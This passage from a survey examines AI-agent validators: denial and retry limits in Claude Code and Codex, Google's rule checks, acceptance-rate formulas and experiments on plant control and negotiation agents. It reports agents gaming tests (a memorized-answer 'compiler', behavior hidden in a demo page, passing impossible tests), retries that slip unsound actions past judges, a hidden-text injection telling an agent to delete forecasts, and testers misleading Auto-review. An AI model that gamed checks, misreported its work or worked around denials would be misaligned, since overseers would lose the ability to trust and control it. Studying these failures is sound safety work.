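In both products, the session can continue after a denial. OpenAI sends the agent the reviewer's reasons and tells it not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The agent may continue only with a "materially safer alternative"; otherwise it must stop and ask the user. Claude Code gives its agent a similar instruction, but in most sessions the reason is now only the name of the matched rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". Software that monitors denials may still receive only the text "Blocked by classifier".

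A written reason for a denial helps the agent, whether it is trying to comply or to get around the block. OpenAI reports that in internal use, Codex found an acceptable way to continue after more than half of denials. If each denial ended the session, even a low false rejection rate would make long tasks impractical.

Letting an agent try again after a denial also gives an unsound proposal more chances to pass. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a certain kind of dangerous action 10% of the time, independently on each attempt. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 27% for three attempts, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty. Real attempts are not independent, because the same judge tends to give similar proposals the same verdict. But the agent can learn from each denial, which could make later attempts more likely to pass.

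Both products therefore limit denials:

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Wider limit | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
| At the limit | Asks the user to approve actions | Interrupts the turn |

A turn in Codex is the agent's work on one user message. A single approval resets Codex's count of consecutive denials, so without the wider limits, an agent could alternate harmless requests with dangerous ones indefinitely.

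Claude Code's limits are fixed, and auto mode resumes when the user approves the action Claude Code asks about. In scripted runs, where nobody can answer, Claude Code used to end the process at the limit. It now refuses the action and lets the agent continue, unless the developer has supplied another way to request approval. This change keeps a few false rejections from ending a long job, but it also removes the hard stop for an agent that keeps trying.

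A user can overrule the judge in either product, within limits. In Claude Code, the user can select a blocked action from a list and let the agent retry it, but the retry goes through the check again. Codex has a similar list, where an approval covers one retry of that exact action. The reviewer can still refuse the retry if its policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

Sometimes a language model judge returns no verdict, for instance because a request times out. Claude Code denies an action when Anthropic's servers fail to give a verdict on it. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

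### Google's company rules and user requests

In coding, the user usually has the authority to approve an action, but a customer who asks a company's agent for a refund does not. Google's semantic governance policies, which were still in preview in November 2026, therefore check that each tool call both fits the user's request and obeys rules the company has written in ordinary English. In Google Cloud's example, a company bars automated refunds above $75, so the judge denies an $89 refund even though the customer asked for it. By contrast, Claude Code's soft rules allow an action if the user explicitly requested it.

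The judge reads the user's prompt, the conversation, the company's rules, the list of available tools and the proposed calls. If a call fails either test, the software replaces it with a denial in the model's response, so the agent never receives an instruction to carry it out.

*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance team's agent. Its one rule is that quarterly results may go only to company addresses until the earnings release. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. Later, the agent reads a document whose hidden text tells it to delete some draft forecasts. The rule does not mention deletions, but the judge denies the call because the user did not ask for it. The judge also needs to know the date of the earnings release, so Google advises companies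 to put such facts in the agent's instructions.

The test against the user's request is on by default, but a company can switch it off. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* describes a dry-run mode, in which the judge records its verdicts and reasons but blocks nothing. A company can use this mode to find badly worded rules before they interrupt work. The judge does not evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it writes them, so agents must call their models without streaming.

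### Flexibility without a guarantee

The case for a model judge is strongest where nobody can list the dangerous actions in advance. An administrator can write a rule in one sentence, change it without new code, and have the model apply it to unforeseen commands. Human approval, the usual alternative, is a weak check because people who must approve every step accept nearly all of them.

A language model validator needs less upkeep than a plant simulation, but it still needs some. Anthropic had more than twenty default block rules at launch, and its documentation now describes more than forty kinds of blocked action. Many of the additions are narrow, such as a block on sending keystrokes to Claude Code's own window. Companies also have to tell the classifier which servers and repositories they trust. Anthropic attributes repeated denials for the same destination mostly to missing information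 of this kind. When the review runs on Anthropic's servers, the built-in rules can differ from the ones Claude Code displays, so a company cannot fully inspect the rules it relies on.

The main argument against model judges is that they offer no guarantee. Google warns that verdicts may vary. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such systems ever to provide deterministic guarantees.

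The errors also concern whether the user consented to an action, the question that justified using a model. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, it took "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to force-push. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for later actions. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

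The proposer and the judge may also make the same mistakes. Claude models review Claude's actions, and OpenAI's models review Codex's. Khullar and colleagues' experiments suggest that a separate context removes much of a model's bias toward its own work, but two models with similar training can still misread a vague request in the same way. Lu and colleagues found that checkers from a different model family help most, which is a reason to mix suppliers. Google's system allows this by accepting agents built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

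An agent and its validator can make the same mistake if they read the same instructions, even if they are different models. Claude Code's agent and classifier both read CLAUDE.md, so if that file wrongly describes a production database as disposable, it could mislead both. Anthropic does not let a project's settings files change the classifier's rules, because a downloaded repository could then include exceptions to them. But CLAUDE.md is commonly in the same repository, and the classifier still reads it.

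### A fixed minimum beneath the model

Some rules do not need a model's judgment. A program can compare a refund with a $75 limit and never misread it. Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026), in *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, combine such rules with a model in software that sets up accounts for new employees. The model chooses one of three levels of scrutiny, which are standard, enhanced and mandatory human approval. A fixed rule separately calculates the minimum level for each employee, and the software applies whichever is stricter:

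final level = the stricter of (model's choice, policy minimum)

The policy requires human approval when a person has high data access and is a manager, executive or contractor. It requires at least enhanced scrutiny for anyone else with high data access and for all other contractors. The employees below are invented.

| New employee | Policy minimum | Model's choice | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
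| Manager, high access | Human approval | Enhanced | Human approval |
| Contractor, low access | Enhanced | Standard | Enhanced |
| Junior employee, low access | Standard | Enhanced | Enhanced |

When several rules apply, the strictest one sets the minimum. If the model returns an unreadable answer, omits its reasons or returns a level other than the three allowed, the software uses a fixed decision that also respects the minimum. A company can change the policy without retraining the model or editing its prompt.

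Pacella and colleagues tested the system on 166 employee profiles, of which 43 required human approval. Without the minimum, the model Qwen2.5 recognized elevated risk but sent none of the 43 to a person. Adding the minimum sent all 43 to a person, as expected, because the same policy determined both the minimum and the right answers. The result without the minimum is more informative because it shows that a model could describe a risk and still choose too low a level every time.

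The other model, llama3.1, sent all 43 cases to a person even without the minimum, but it also sent many that did not need approval. A minimum cannot correct that error because it only raises the level. The test also could not show any benefit from letting the model decide when to require human approval, since every referral beyond the policy's requirements counted as unnecessary. A model might be useful for catching risky cases that the policy does not cover, but testing that would require a standard independent of the policy.

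The guarantee also depends on the employee's record being correct, the policy being right, and later software following the decision. It ensures that a case reaches a person, who may still approve it without looking closely.

Claude Code's ask rules can play a similar role. A company that wants a person to approve every push can add a rule for commands that begin with "git push", and Claude Code will request approval before the classifier gives a verdict. But the rule matches the command's text, so it misses equivalent commands with an option in the middle, such as "git -C folder push". By contrast, the employee records in Pacella and colleagues' system have fixed fields, so a high-access contractor is always recorded the same way. For shell commands, Anthropic suggests adding a custom script that inspects the full command before it runs.

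## What an acceptance rate can reveal about a model, in theory

A high acceptance rate can mean that a model proposes good actions or that its validator lets bad ones through. Telling the two apart requires knowing the validator's error rates. A short formula relates the acceptance rate to those error rates and the share of proposals that are sound.

### The formula and its inverse

Let *a* be the acceptance rate and *p* the share of proposals that are sound. Let *s* be the share of sound proposals that the validator accepts, which is 1 minus the false rejection rate, and let *f* be the false acceptance rate. Accepted sound proposals make up *p* × *s* of everything submitted, and accepted unsound proposals make up (1 − *p*) × *f*. Together they give

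a = p·s + (1 − p)·f

In the earlier invented table of 1,000 proposals, *p* is 0.95, *s* is 0.98 and *f* is 0.20. The formula gives 0.931 + 0.010 = 0.941, which matches the table's acceptance rate of 94.1%.

Someone who knows *a*, *s* and *f* can work backwards. Subtracting *f* from both sides leaves a − f = p(s − f), so

p = (a − f) ÷ (s − f)

For the same table, this is (0.941 − 0.20) ÷ (0.98 − 0.20) = 0.95.

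Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from a test that makes mistakes. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a study in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The test detects 94.1% of infections but also gives a positive result for 3.1% of uninfected people, so more than half of the positives could be errors. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is that large mostly because the 3.1% came from only 32 uninfected people.

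*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes the same correction for model judges. The correction treats a judge's approval rate like a rate of positive tests, which requires checking the judge against cases with known answers.

### Missing and borrowed error rates

Without *s* and *f*, the acceptance rate does not narrow down *p* at all. Each of the invented validators below accepts 90% of proposals:

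| Sound proposals accepted (*s*) | Unsound proposals accepted (*f*) | Share of sound proposals (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 94% |
| 99% | 50% | 82% |
| 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | Any value |

The validator in the last row treats sound and unsound proposals alike, so its acceptance rate would be 90% even if every proposal were unsound. If *f* is known but *s* is not, *p* must be at least (a − f) ÷ (1 − f), because *s* cannot exceed 1. With an acceptance rate of 90% and a false acceptance rate of 20%, at least 87.5% of the proposals are sound.

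The estimate becomes unstable as *s* approaches *f*, because the formula divides by the difference between them. An error of one percentage point in *a* shifts *p* by about 1.3 points when *s* is 0.98 and *f* is 0.20, but by 10 points when *s* is 0.90 and *f* is 0.80. The result can also fall below 0 or above 1, which Edwards and colleagues treat as a sign that the assumed error rates do not fit the data.

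The error rates must also apply to the proposals being judged. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measures how often GPT-5.4 errs in recognizing similar items on 164 pairs, then uses those rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. This works only if the model's error rates are the same on the larger set. *From Alarms to Probabilities* describes a case where that assumption fails. People reviewing machine vibration recordings had a false positive rate of 57.9% on a set of especially hard cases, but the study assumes a rate of only 5% to 10% on easy ones. It therefore corrects the two groups separately.

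A validator's error rates can also change with the model that writes the proposals. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, studied solutions to short programming problems, using the original tests as the validator and a larger set of tests as the standard of correctness. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o. One likely reason is that a strong model's wrong programs are closer to correct. A company that upgrades its coding model could therefore see acceptance rise partly because the validator catches a smaller share of the new model's mistakes.

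Borrowed error rates can reverse a comparison between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but raw verdicts from a model judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. For this judge, s − f was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind. With separate error rates, the interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead, which is too wide to be useful. Another method, which relies more on the answers with known grades when the judge is poor, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points rather than 4.8.

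### When dangerous actions are rare

Even good error rates leave the acceptance rate insensitive to rare dangers. Suppose a validator has a false rejection rate of 0.4% and a false acceptance rate of 17%, the figures that Anthropic published for the launch version of auto mode. The expected results for 10,000 actions are:

| Dangerous actions | Total blocks | Correct blocks | Dangerous actions allowed | Acceptance rate |
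|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 99.60% |
| 10 | 48 | 8 | 2 | 99.52% |
| 100 | 123 | 83 | 17 | 98.77% |

If none of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the validator blocks 0.4% of them, or 40. If ten are dangerous, it blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40, and 83% of the ten dangerous ones, or about 8. About one block in six is then correct, and about two dangerous actions go through. Anthropic measured the two error rates on different samples, so this is an illustration, not an estimate of what happens in auto mode.

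The acceptance rate differs by only 0.08 percentage points between the first two rows. Chance alone could easily produce 48 blocks where the expected number is 40. A slightly stricter validator could also explain the difference, since a false rejection rate of 0.5% would produce 50 blocks even with no dangerous actions.

The inverse formula doesn't solve this problem. It can be rewritten to give the share of unsound proposals directly:

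1 − p = (s − a) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose all 10,000 actions are harmless and the validator blocks 0.5% of them, but an analyst believes the false rejection rate is 0.4%. The formula gives (0.996 − 0.995) ÷ (0.996 − 0.17), or about 0.12%, so the analyst would report 12 dangerous actions when there were none. An error of 0.1 percentage points in *s* can completely change the estimated number of dangerous actions, even though it hardly affects the estimated share of sound proposals.

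### What retries do to the totals

Many systems let the model try again after a rejection. Suppose half of a model's proposals are sound, and the validator accepts 90% of sound proposals and 10% of unsound ones. On each attempt, the system has a 45% chance of executing a sound proposal, a 5% chance of executing an unsound one, and a 50% chance of rejecting the proposal. If attempts are independent and the system stops at the first acceptance, the chance of four rejections in a row is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

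| Attempts allowed | Tasks ending in an accepted proposal | Sound proposal executed | Unsound proposal executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 2 | 75% | 67.5% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 93.75% | 84.4% | 9.4% |
| No limit | 100% | 90% | 10% |

With four attempts, the share of tasks that end in an accepted proposal rises from 50% to about 94%, although neither the model nor the validator has improved. The share of tasks in which the system executes an unsound proposal rises from 5% to about 9.4%. The share of accepted proposals that are sound stays at 90%.

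Iyengar proves the general formula. For *n* independent attempts at a task with fixed rates, the chance of executing a sound proposal is

(p·s ÷ a) × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ)

The first factor is the share of accepted proposals that are sound, and the second is the chance that the validator accepts at least one proposal. More attempts increase only the second factor, so the product cannot exceed the first. In the example, retries are worthwhile unless executing an unsound proposal does more than nine times as much harm as executing a sound one does good, in which case even the first attempt is not worthwhile.

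Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks are much harder than others. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from the MATH benchmark on an average of 27% of attempts. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Differences in difficulty also make later acceptances less trustworthy. The tasks that reach a third attempt are mostly hard ones, where the model's proposals are more often wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes this with a simple model of Llama 3.1 8B on programming problems, in which 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. Llama writes a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, and the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong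 ones. Then 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 42% on the second and 58% on the third.

When Stroebl and colleagues wrote their paper, many researchers hoped that weaker models could match stronger ones by making more attempts. Stroebl and colleagues pointed out that this cannot work if the strong model's first attempts are correct more often than the weak model's programs that pass the tests. They also found that the best number of attempts was often below ten. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number was at most five for all four models they compared.

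Later work supports the ceiling but not a single recommended number of attempts. Iyengar found that the best number of attempts and the best strictness for the judge varied with the task, the models and the cost of each attempt. For one software agent on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, a model judge with a fixed threshold reduced the share of issues resolved in a single attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct solutions and the agent could not try again. A judge helped when the agent had more attempts, and a strict one worked best with four or more.

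Adding judges and taking a majority vote raises the ceiling only if it increases the acceptance of correct answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Going from one judge call to nine therefore brought essentially no gain, as acceptance rose from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the extra calls raised the share of correct final answers by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points.

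Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models have more "false positives", while Iyengar reports that stronger models have a higher false positive rate. They measure different things: Stroebl and colleagues count wrong programs as a share of accepted programs, while Iyengar's rate is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs, only about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong.

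### Better proposals or a better fit to the validator

The retry formula assumes that each attempt is independent of the earlier ones, but a model often receives an error message or a reason for the rejection. It may use this feedback to fix the fault, which increases *p*, or it may find a proposal that passes with the fault still present, which increases *f*. Either change raises the acceptance rate.

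Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, observed both effects. They gave models security-related programming tasks, returned the failures from one set of tests, and checked the final programs with hidden tests. To isolate the effect of feedback, they started from the same first drafts with and without it. Across 465 drafts, sending all the failure messages turned 83 failures on the hidden tests into successes and 3 successes into failures.

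The number of programs that passed all the visible tests rose from 213 to 360. Among those, the number that failed hidden tests rose from 12 (5.6%) to 49 (13.6%). The feedback produced more correct programs, but it also made a passing result less reliable. More rounds of feedback would not fix the remaining faults, because no visible test exposed them.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made the second effect easier to isolate by changing tests to contradict the written instructions, so any program that passed had to violate those instructions. Allowing models from 2025 several submissions with feedback raised their average pass rate from 80% to 83% on normal tasks and from 33% to 38% on impossible tasks. Letting models stop and flag a faulty task for a person helped some of them. With this option, GPT-5's pass rate on the impossible tasks fell from 54% to 9%.

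A proposal can also pass the tests while omitting part of the request. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked agents running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild a data table as a reusable software library. The 222 tests had to run on a demonstration page that used the library. Agents without access to the tests passed between 148 and 189 of them. With access, 11 of 12 runs passed 221 or 222. But in 7 of the 12, the agent had put some of the required behavior directly into the demonstration page and left the corresponding library code unused or missing. In one such run, disabling the library's column-resizing code did not change the test results. The study covered one task and 18 runs, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

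*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 larger projects, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, so those scores barely distinguished strong models from weak ones. The hidden scores differed widely. Claude Code, for example, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The worst gaps were generally larger in bigger projects, and further rounds of revision did not reliably close them.

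Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that an agent earns a high score without doing the intended task. That label fits their most extreme case, a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized answers to the visible tests. It fits less well where an agent built the features honestly but failed to make them work together. In both cases, the acceptance rate overstates the quality of the work.

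Developers can also create this problem by rewarding a model during training for satisfying a validator. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models learned to score higher on a list of criteria while their answers became worse overall. A stronger judge reduced the decline but did not prevent it, because the list omitted qualities such as conciseness. Even in the most favorable case, judges who ignored the list preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 37.6% of the time.

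According to *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge that sees a proposed answer without a reference answer tends to reward plausibility. Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer first reduced its false acceptance rate from 71.9% to 1.2%. This remedy depends on the judge being able to solve the problem, and it is harder to apply when a task has many acceptable solutions.

### Other reasons for the rate to change

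An acceptance rate can also change while the model stays exactly the same:

- Harder tasks usually mean fewer sound proposals. If the validator accepts 90% of sound proposals and 10% of unsound ones, a fall in *p* from 50% to 30% reduces the acceptance rate from 50% to 34%. Difficulty can change the validator's error rates too. Iyengar found that a model judge was more lenient on easy software issues.
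- A stricter validator accepts less, as with the cautious first stage of Anthropic's classifier.
- Retry rules change which tasks generate the most proposals. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance that the validator accepts each proposal, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. With one attempt per task, the acceptance rate is 50%. With up to four, the hard tasks generate about three times as many proposals as the easy ones, and the acceptance rate falls to about 30%. Meanwhile, the share of tasks that end in an accepted proposal rises to 67%.
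- The denominator can be proposals, tasks or all actions. In the earlier example with four attempts, the validator accepts 50% of proposals, but 94% of tasks end in an accepted proposal. The Codex snapshot showed a smaller difference of this kind, between reviewed actions and all actions.

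## Controlled experiments on whether validation improves results

Experimenters can test whether a validator improves results by running the same system on the same tasks with and without it, since a high acceptance rate does not establish that the validator helps. Vyas and Mercangöz ran this comparison in their simulated chemical plant, where the main result is whether the plant keeps running.

### Twenty faults and five set-ups

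Vyas and Mercangöz wrote 20 fault scenarios. Ten involve a single fault, such as a failed pump, a leak or a sensor that reads too low, and ten combine two or three faults. Without an agent, the plant stops in 18 of the 20 scenarios. In those 18, the simulation keeps the faults active for at least ten minutes after the plant would have stopped, so an agent cannot succeed by waiting for them to clear.

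The experiment compared five set-ups. In the unvalidated set-up, the software carried out the model's first plan that passed the executability check. In each of the other four, the plan also went to one validator: a model judge (a second call to the model that wrote the plan), the digital twin, ADMIT's rules on evidence, authority and procedure (T0–T3), or those rules plus a 30-minute projection (T0–T4).

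The agent followed one of two procedures. Under repeated decisions, it could act every five minutes for as long as the monitoring software detected a fault. Under event-driven decisions, it acted once per fault episode, and again only if a new high-priority alarm sounded or another pump failed. Vyas and Mercangöz tested GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, under both procedures, and three small open-weight models under event-driven decisions only. They completed 500 runs in total. The table gives the number of scenarios, out of 20, in which the plant stopped.

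| Model | Unvalidated | Model judge | Digital twin | ADMIT T0–T4 | ADMIT T0–T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5 nano, event-driven | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen3 8B, event-driven | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B, event-driven | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, event-driven | 13 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 7 |

Even the unvalidated agents prevented many stops. Validation helped most where the unvalidated agent did worst. Repeated decisions gave GPT-5 nano many chances to make things worse, and the digital twin and T0–T3 each reduced its stops from nine to five. T0–T3 reduced Llama's stops from 13 to seven. No validator changed Mistral's total, and T0–T3 added one stop to Qwen3's.

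The model judge had the weakest results. It worsened outcomes in two of the five rows, improved them slightly in one, and made no difference in two. With GPT-5 nano under repeated decisions, it allowed some plans that led to stops and rejected others that could have helped.

Adding a check did not reliably help either. T0–T4 contains every rule in T0–T3, but it had more stops in three rows and fewer in one. This may be because ADMIT sends no new command when every plan fails, so a projection that rejects an imperfect plan can leave the plant with no help.

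In each of seven scenarios, most set-ups failed. Four involved a loss of cooling in the condenser, which turns the column's vapor back into liquid, and three involved a leak from the drum that collects this liquid. In a separate analysis of the four cooling failures, Vyas and Mercangöz tried a range of single commands and found none that was projected to keep the plant within its limits. Combinations of commands might still work, but a validator cannot help if the model proposes nothing that would. Seven is also the most common number of stops in the table, so a validator probably had little room to improve the results of GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 and Mistral under event-driven decisions.

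Vyas and Mercangöz also estimated how much money each set-up saved, but about 90% of the estimated loss without an agent comes from an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop, so the savings depend mostly on the number of stops.

### What the validators changed

The leaking drum is the clearest case of a validator preventing harm. Liquid leaves the drum in two streams, one that returns to the column and one that becomes product. An automatic controller keeps the drum's level steady by changing the product flow. The leak drained 100 kmol per hour, more than the normal product flow of 73.2, so the controller could not have offset it even by stopping the product flow.

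When the unvalidated GPT-5 nano agent lowered the target level, the controller drew off even more product, so the stop came at about 23 minutes instead of about 46. In the digital-twin set-up, the executed plan reduced the plant's feed and raised the temperature target at the top of the column. The higher target reduced the flow of liquid back to the column, and the drum held enough liquid until the simulation ended the leak.

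A slower failure also came from an action that helped one part of the plant at the expense of another. When the reactor's hydrogen vent deteriorated, the unvalidated agent repeatedly cut the feed and changed the pressure target. The plant survived the fault but stopped after about 237 minutes because the drum had run low. The judge approved similar changes, and that run ended at about 246 minutes. The action selected using the digital twin kept the plant running to the end.

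More information did not reliably prevent such mistakes. In a follow-up on six failed scenarios, Vyas and Mercangöz gave GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini an operating manual, a description of how the plant behaves or extra details about the controllers. In several trials, both models still proposed sending more liquid back to the column while the drum was draining.

In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the unvalidated Llama agent did nothing, but with T0–T3 it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. A check that only rejects plans cannot make a model act, so this improvement probably came from another part of the ADMIT set-up. The structured record that ADMIT requires, or the feedback on a failed record, might have steered a weak model toward a usable command. The experiment cannot separate these effects from that of the gates.

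### Few first proposals accepted, few stops

When GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions, the digital twin accepted the first proposal in only 3% of them, yet that set-up tied for the fewest stops. To pass immediately, a plan must restore normal operation within a 30-minute projection that assumes the fault continues. Few plans can do that while a drum is leaking or a vent is partly blocked. But the twin can later carry out a rejected plan that is better than doing nothing, so many plans that failed the first test still reached the plant.

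The twin writes no commands, so every command that helped save the plant came from GPT-5 nano. The 3% therefore does not show that the model's proposals were nearly worthless. The unvalidated set-up carried out every first proposal that passed the executability check, and the plant stopped in nine scenarios. Vyas and Mercangöz conclude that validators cannot be ranked by rejection counts. They recommend judging a validator by the stops it avoids, the recoveries it still allows, the money saved and the cost of each decision.

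### Time and tokens

The better results often required considerably more computation. The figures below are for GPT-5 nano under event-driven decisions. Model suppliers charge by the token, a short piece of text.

| Set-up | Tokens for 20 scenarios | Seconds per decision | Plant stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvalidated | 0.9 million | 8 | 7 |
| Model judge | 2.7 million | 20 | 6 |
| Digital twin | 2.8 million | 118 | 7 |
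| ADMIT T0–T4 | 8.0 million | 99 | 7 |
| ADMIT T0–T3 | 4.8 million | 28 | 5 |

T0–T3 used about five times as many tokens as the unvalidated set-up, mainly because of longer records and repeated attempts. The digital twin used fewer tokens but much more time, because the simulation took up 117 of its 147 minutes of decision time. These 100 runs together cost only $1.58 in model charges, excluding the computer that ran the simulations and the work of building the plant model and the rules.

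Delay is the more serious drawback. Mistral, running on a local graphics processor, took 76 seconds per decision without validation and 405 seconds with the digital twin, and the number of stops was the same.

### Limits of the plant experiment

Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination of model, procedure, validator and scenario only once. A language model can answer differently on a second run, so a difference of one or two stops may be chance. The large differences for Llama and for GPT-5 nano under repeated decisions are less likely to be chance, and the recorded actions suggest how they arose.

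The other limits concern what the experiment compared:

- A real digital twin would make errors that this exact copy of the plant did not, so the results probably flatter both set-ups that use a projection.
- Because the plant's clock stopped during decisions, the slowest set-ups paid no penalty for delay.
- The set-ups differed in more than their validators. Both ADMIT set-ups used a language model to plan the recovery before proposing commands, and other set-ups could use a different planner.
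- The two procedures also differed in how the software diagnosed faults and reported rejections. The fall in GPT-5 nano's unvalidated stops from nine to seven cannot be attributed to less frequent decisions alone.
- Vyas and Mercangöz both helped to write *ADMITBench*, so they were testing a framework that they had helped to develop. They also generated its rules for this plant from the same definitions as the simulation. An outside team writing rules for an unfamiliar plant might get worse results.

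The ADMIT paper reports the results that count against ADMIT, and the code and the record of every run are public, so others can repeat the comparison. The four models tested were far weaker than the best available in late 2026. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes for a validator to catch, or it might make better use of the reasons for a rejection.

### Blocking and repairing in negotiations

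Llama's results suggest that what happens after a rejection can matter as much as the rejection. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Organizational Control Layer*. Their system, OCL, checks what a selling agent proposes to say or agree to before the message reaches the buyer. The simulated buyers make absurdly low offers, ask for private data, try to take over the agent's role or waste its time.

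Shi and colleagues ran 50 buyer profiles through several set-ups with the model Qwen-plus. The seller may not accept less than 90 or charge more than the buyer's limit of 120. Other rules cover the seller's role, the format of prices and private information. A deal is valid if the seller reached it without breaking a rule.

| Set-up | Negotiations with a violation | Valid deals | Mean rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
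| No control | 94% | 6% | 3.1 |
| Policy in the prompt only | 98% | 2% | 3.0 |
| Check on the minimum price only | 42% | 50% | 3.3 |
| OCL, blocking only | 0% | 60% | 8.5 |
| OCL, blocking and replacement | 0% | 94% | 3.1 |

Putting the policy in the prompt did not help. The two OCL set-ups had no recorded violations, but this is weak evidence of broader safety because the experiment counted violations with the same kind of rules that OCL enforced. A message that was harmful in a way the rules did not cover would have counted as compliant.

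The difference in valid deals is more informative. When OCL only blocked messages, many negotiations continued without reaching agreement. In the full version, fixed code replaces a rejected action with a permitted one and checks the replacement. For example, if the seller offers 80, the code changes the offer to 90. Replacing rejected actions raised the rate of valid deals from 60% to 94% without adding violations.

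With GPT-5.4-mini, OCL reduced the share of negotiations with a violation from 88% to zero and raised the share of valid deals from 12% to 96%. The seller's average reward, roughly the price minus 90, fell from 27.0 to 18.4, but the 27.0 included deals that broke the rules, so not all of it was legitimate profit.

Shi and colleagues also compared OCL with ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns written company policies into code. Both systems enforced the same rules on the same 50 buyer profiles. OCL rejected 75 of 163 first drafts (46%), and ToolGuard rejected 120 of 174 (69%). Despite the large difference in rejection rates, the results were nearly the same. Neither system recorded any violations, and the valid-deal rate was 88% for OCL and 92% for ToolGuard, a difference that chance could easily explain.

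OCL helped in three of the five market conditions that Shi and colleagues compared in a separate test. They measured the rate of deals priced between the seller's minimum and the buyer's limit. With the standard prices, for example, OCL raised it from 56% to 74%. The rate fell from 92% to 88% when the permitted range was only 115 to 120, and from 80% to 68% when the seller opened at 260 instead of 180. The experiment did not establish why it fell in these two conditions.

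### Testing new rules before using them

Fixed rules miss failures that nobody foresaw, so OCL can also propose new rules after a violation. It tests each candidate rule on three hostile and three harmless buyer profiles. A candidate passes only if it leaves no violations, blocks at least one bad message and does not cause more safe messages to be blocked. It must also either block more violations or preserve the number of successful deals.

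Only three of the 26 candidate rules passed, and all three concerned payment details or payments outside the platform. One rejected rule was that the seller should not trust buyers who claimed special authority, such as approval from a chief technology officer. The rule is sensible in principle, but it caught none of the violations in the test.

Shi and colleagues then compared three sets of rules on 60 new buyer profiles, running each profile three times with Qwen-plus. For a result to count as valid in this experiment, OCL also had to block no safe messages.

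| Rules | Hostile negotiations with a violation | Harmless negotiations with a false block | Valid results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules only | 57.0% | 0% | 54.4% |
| Fixed rules and the three tested rules | 31.1% | 0% | 57.8% |
| Fixed rules and all 26 candidates | 28.9% | 13.3% | 46.7% |

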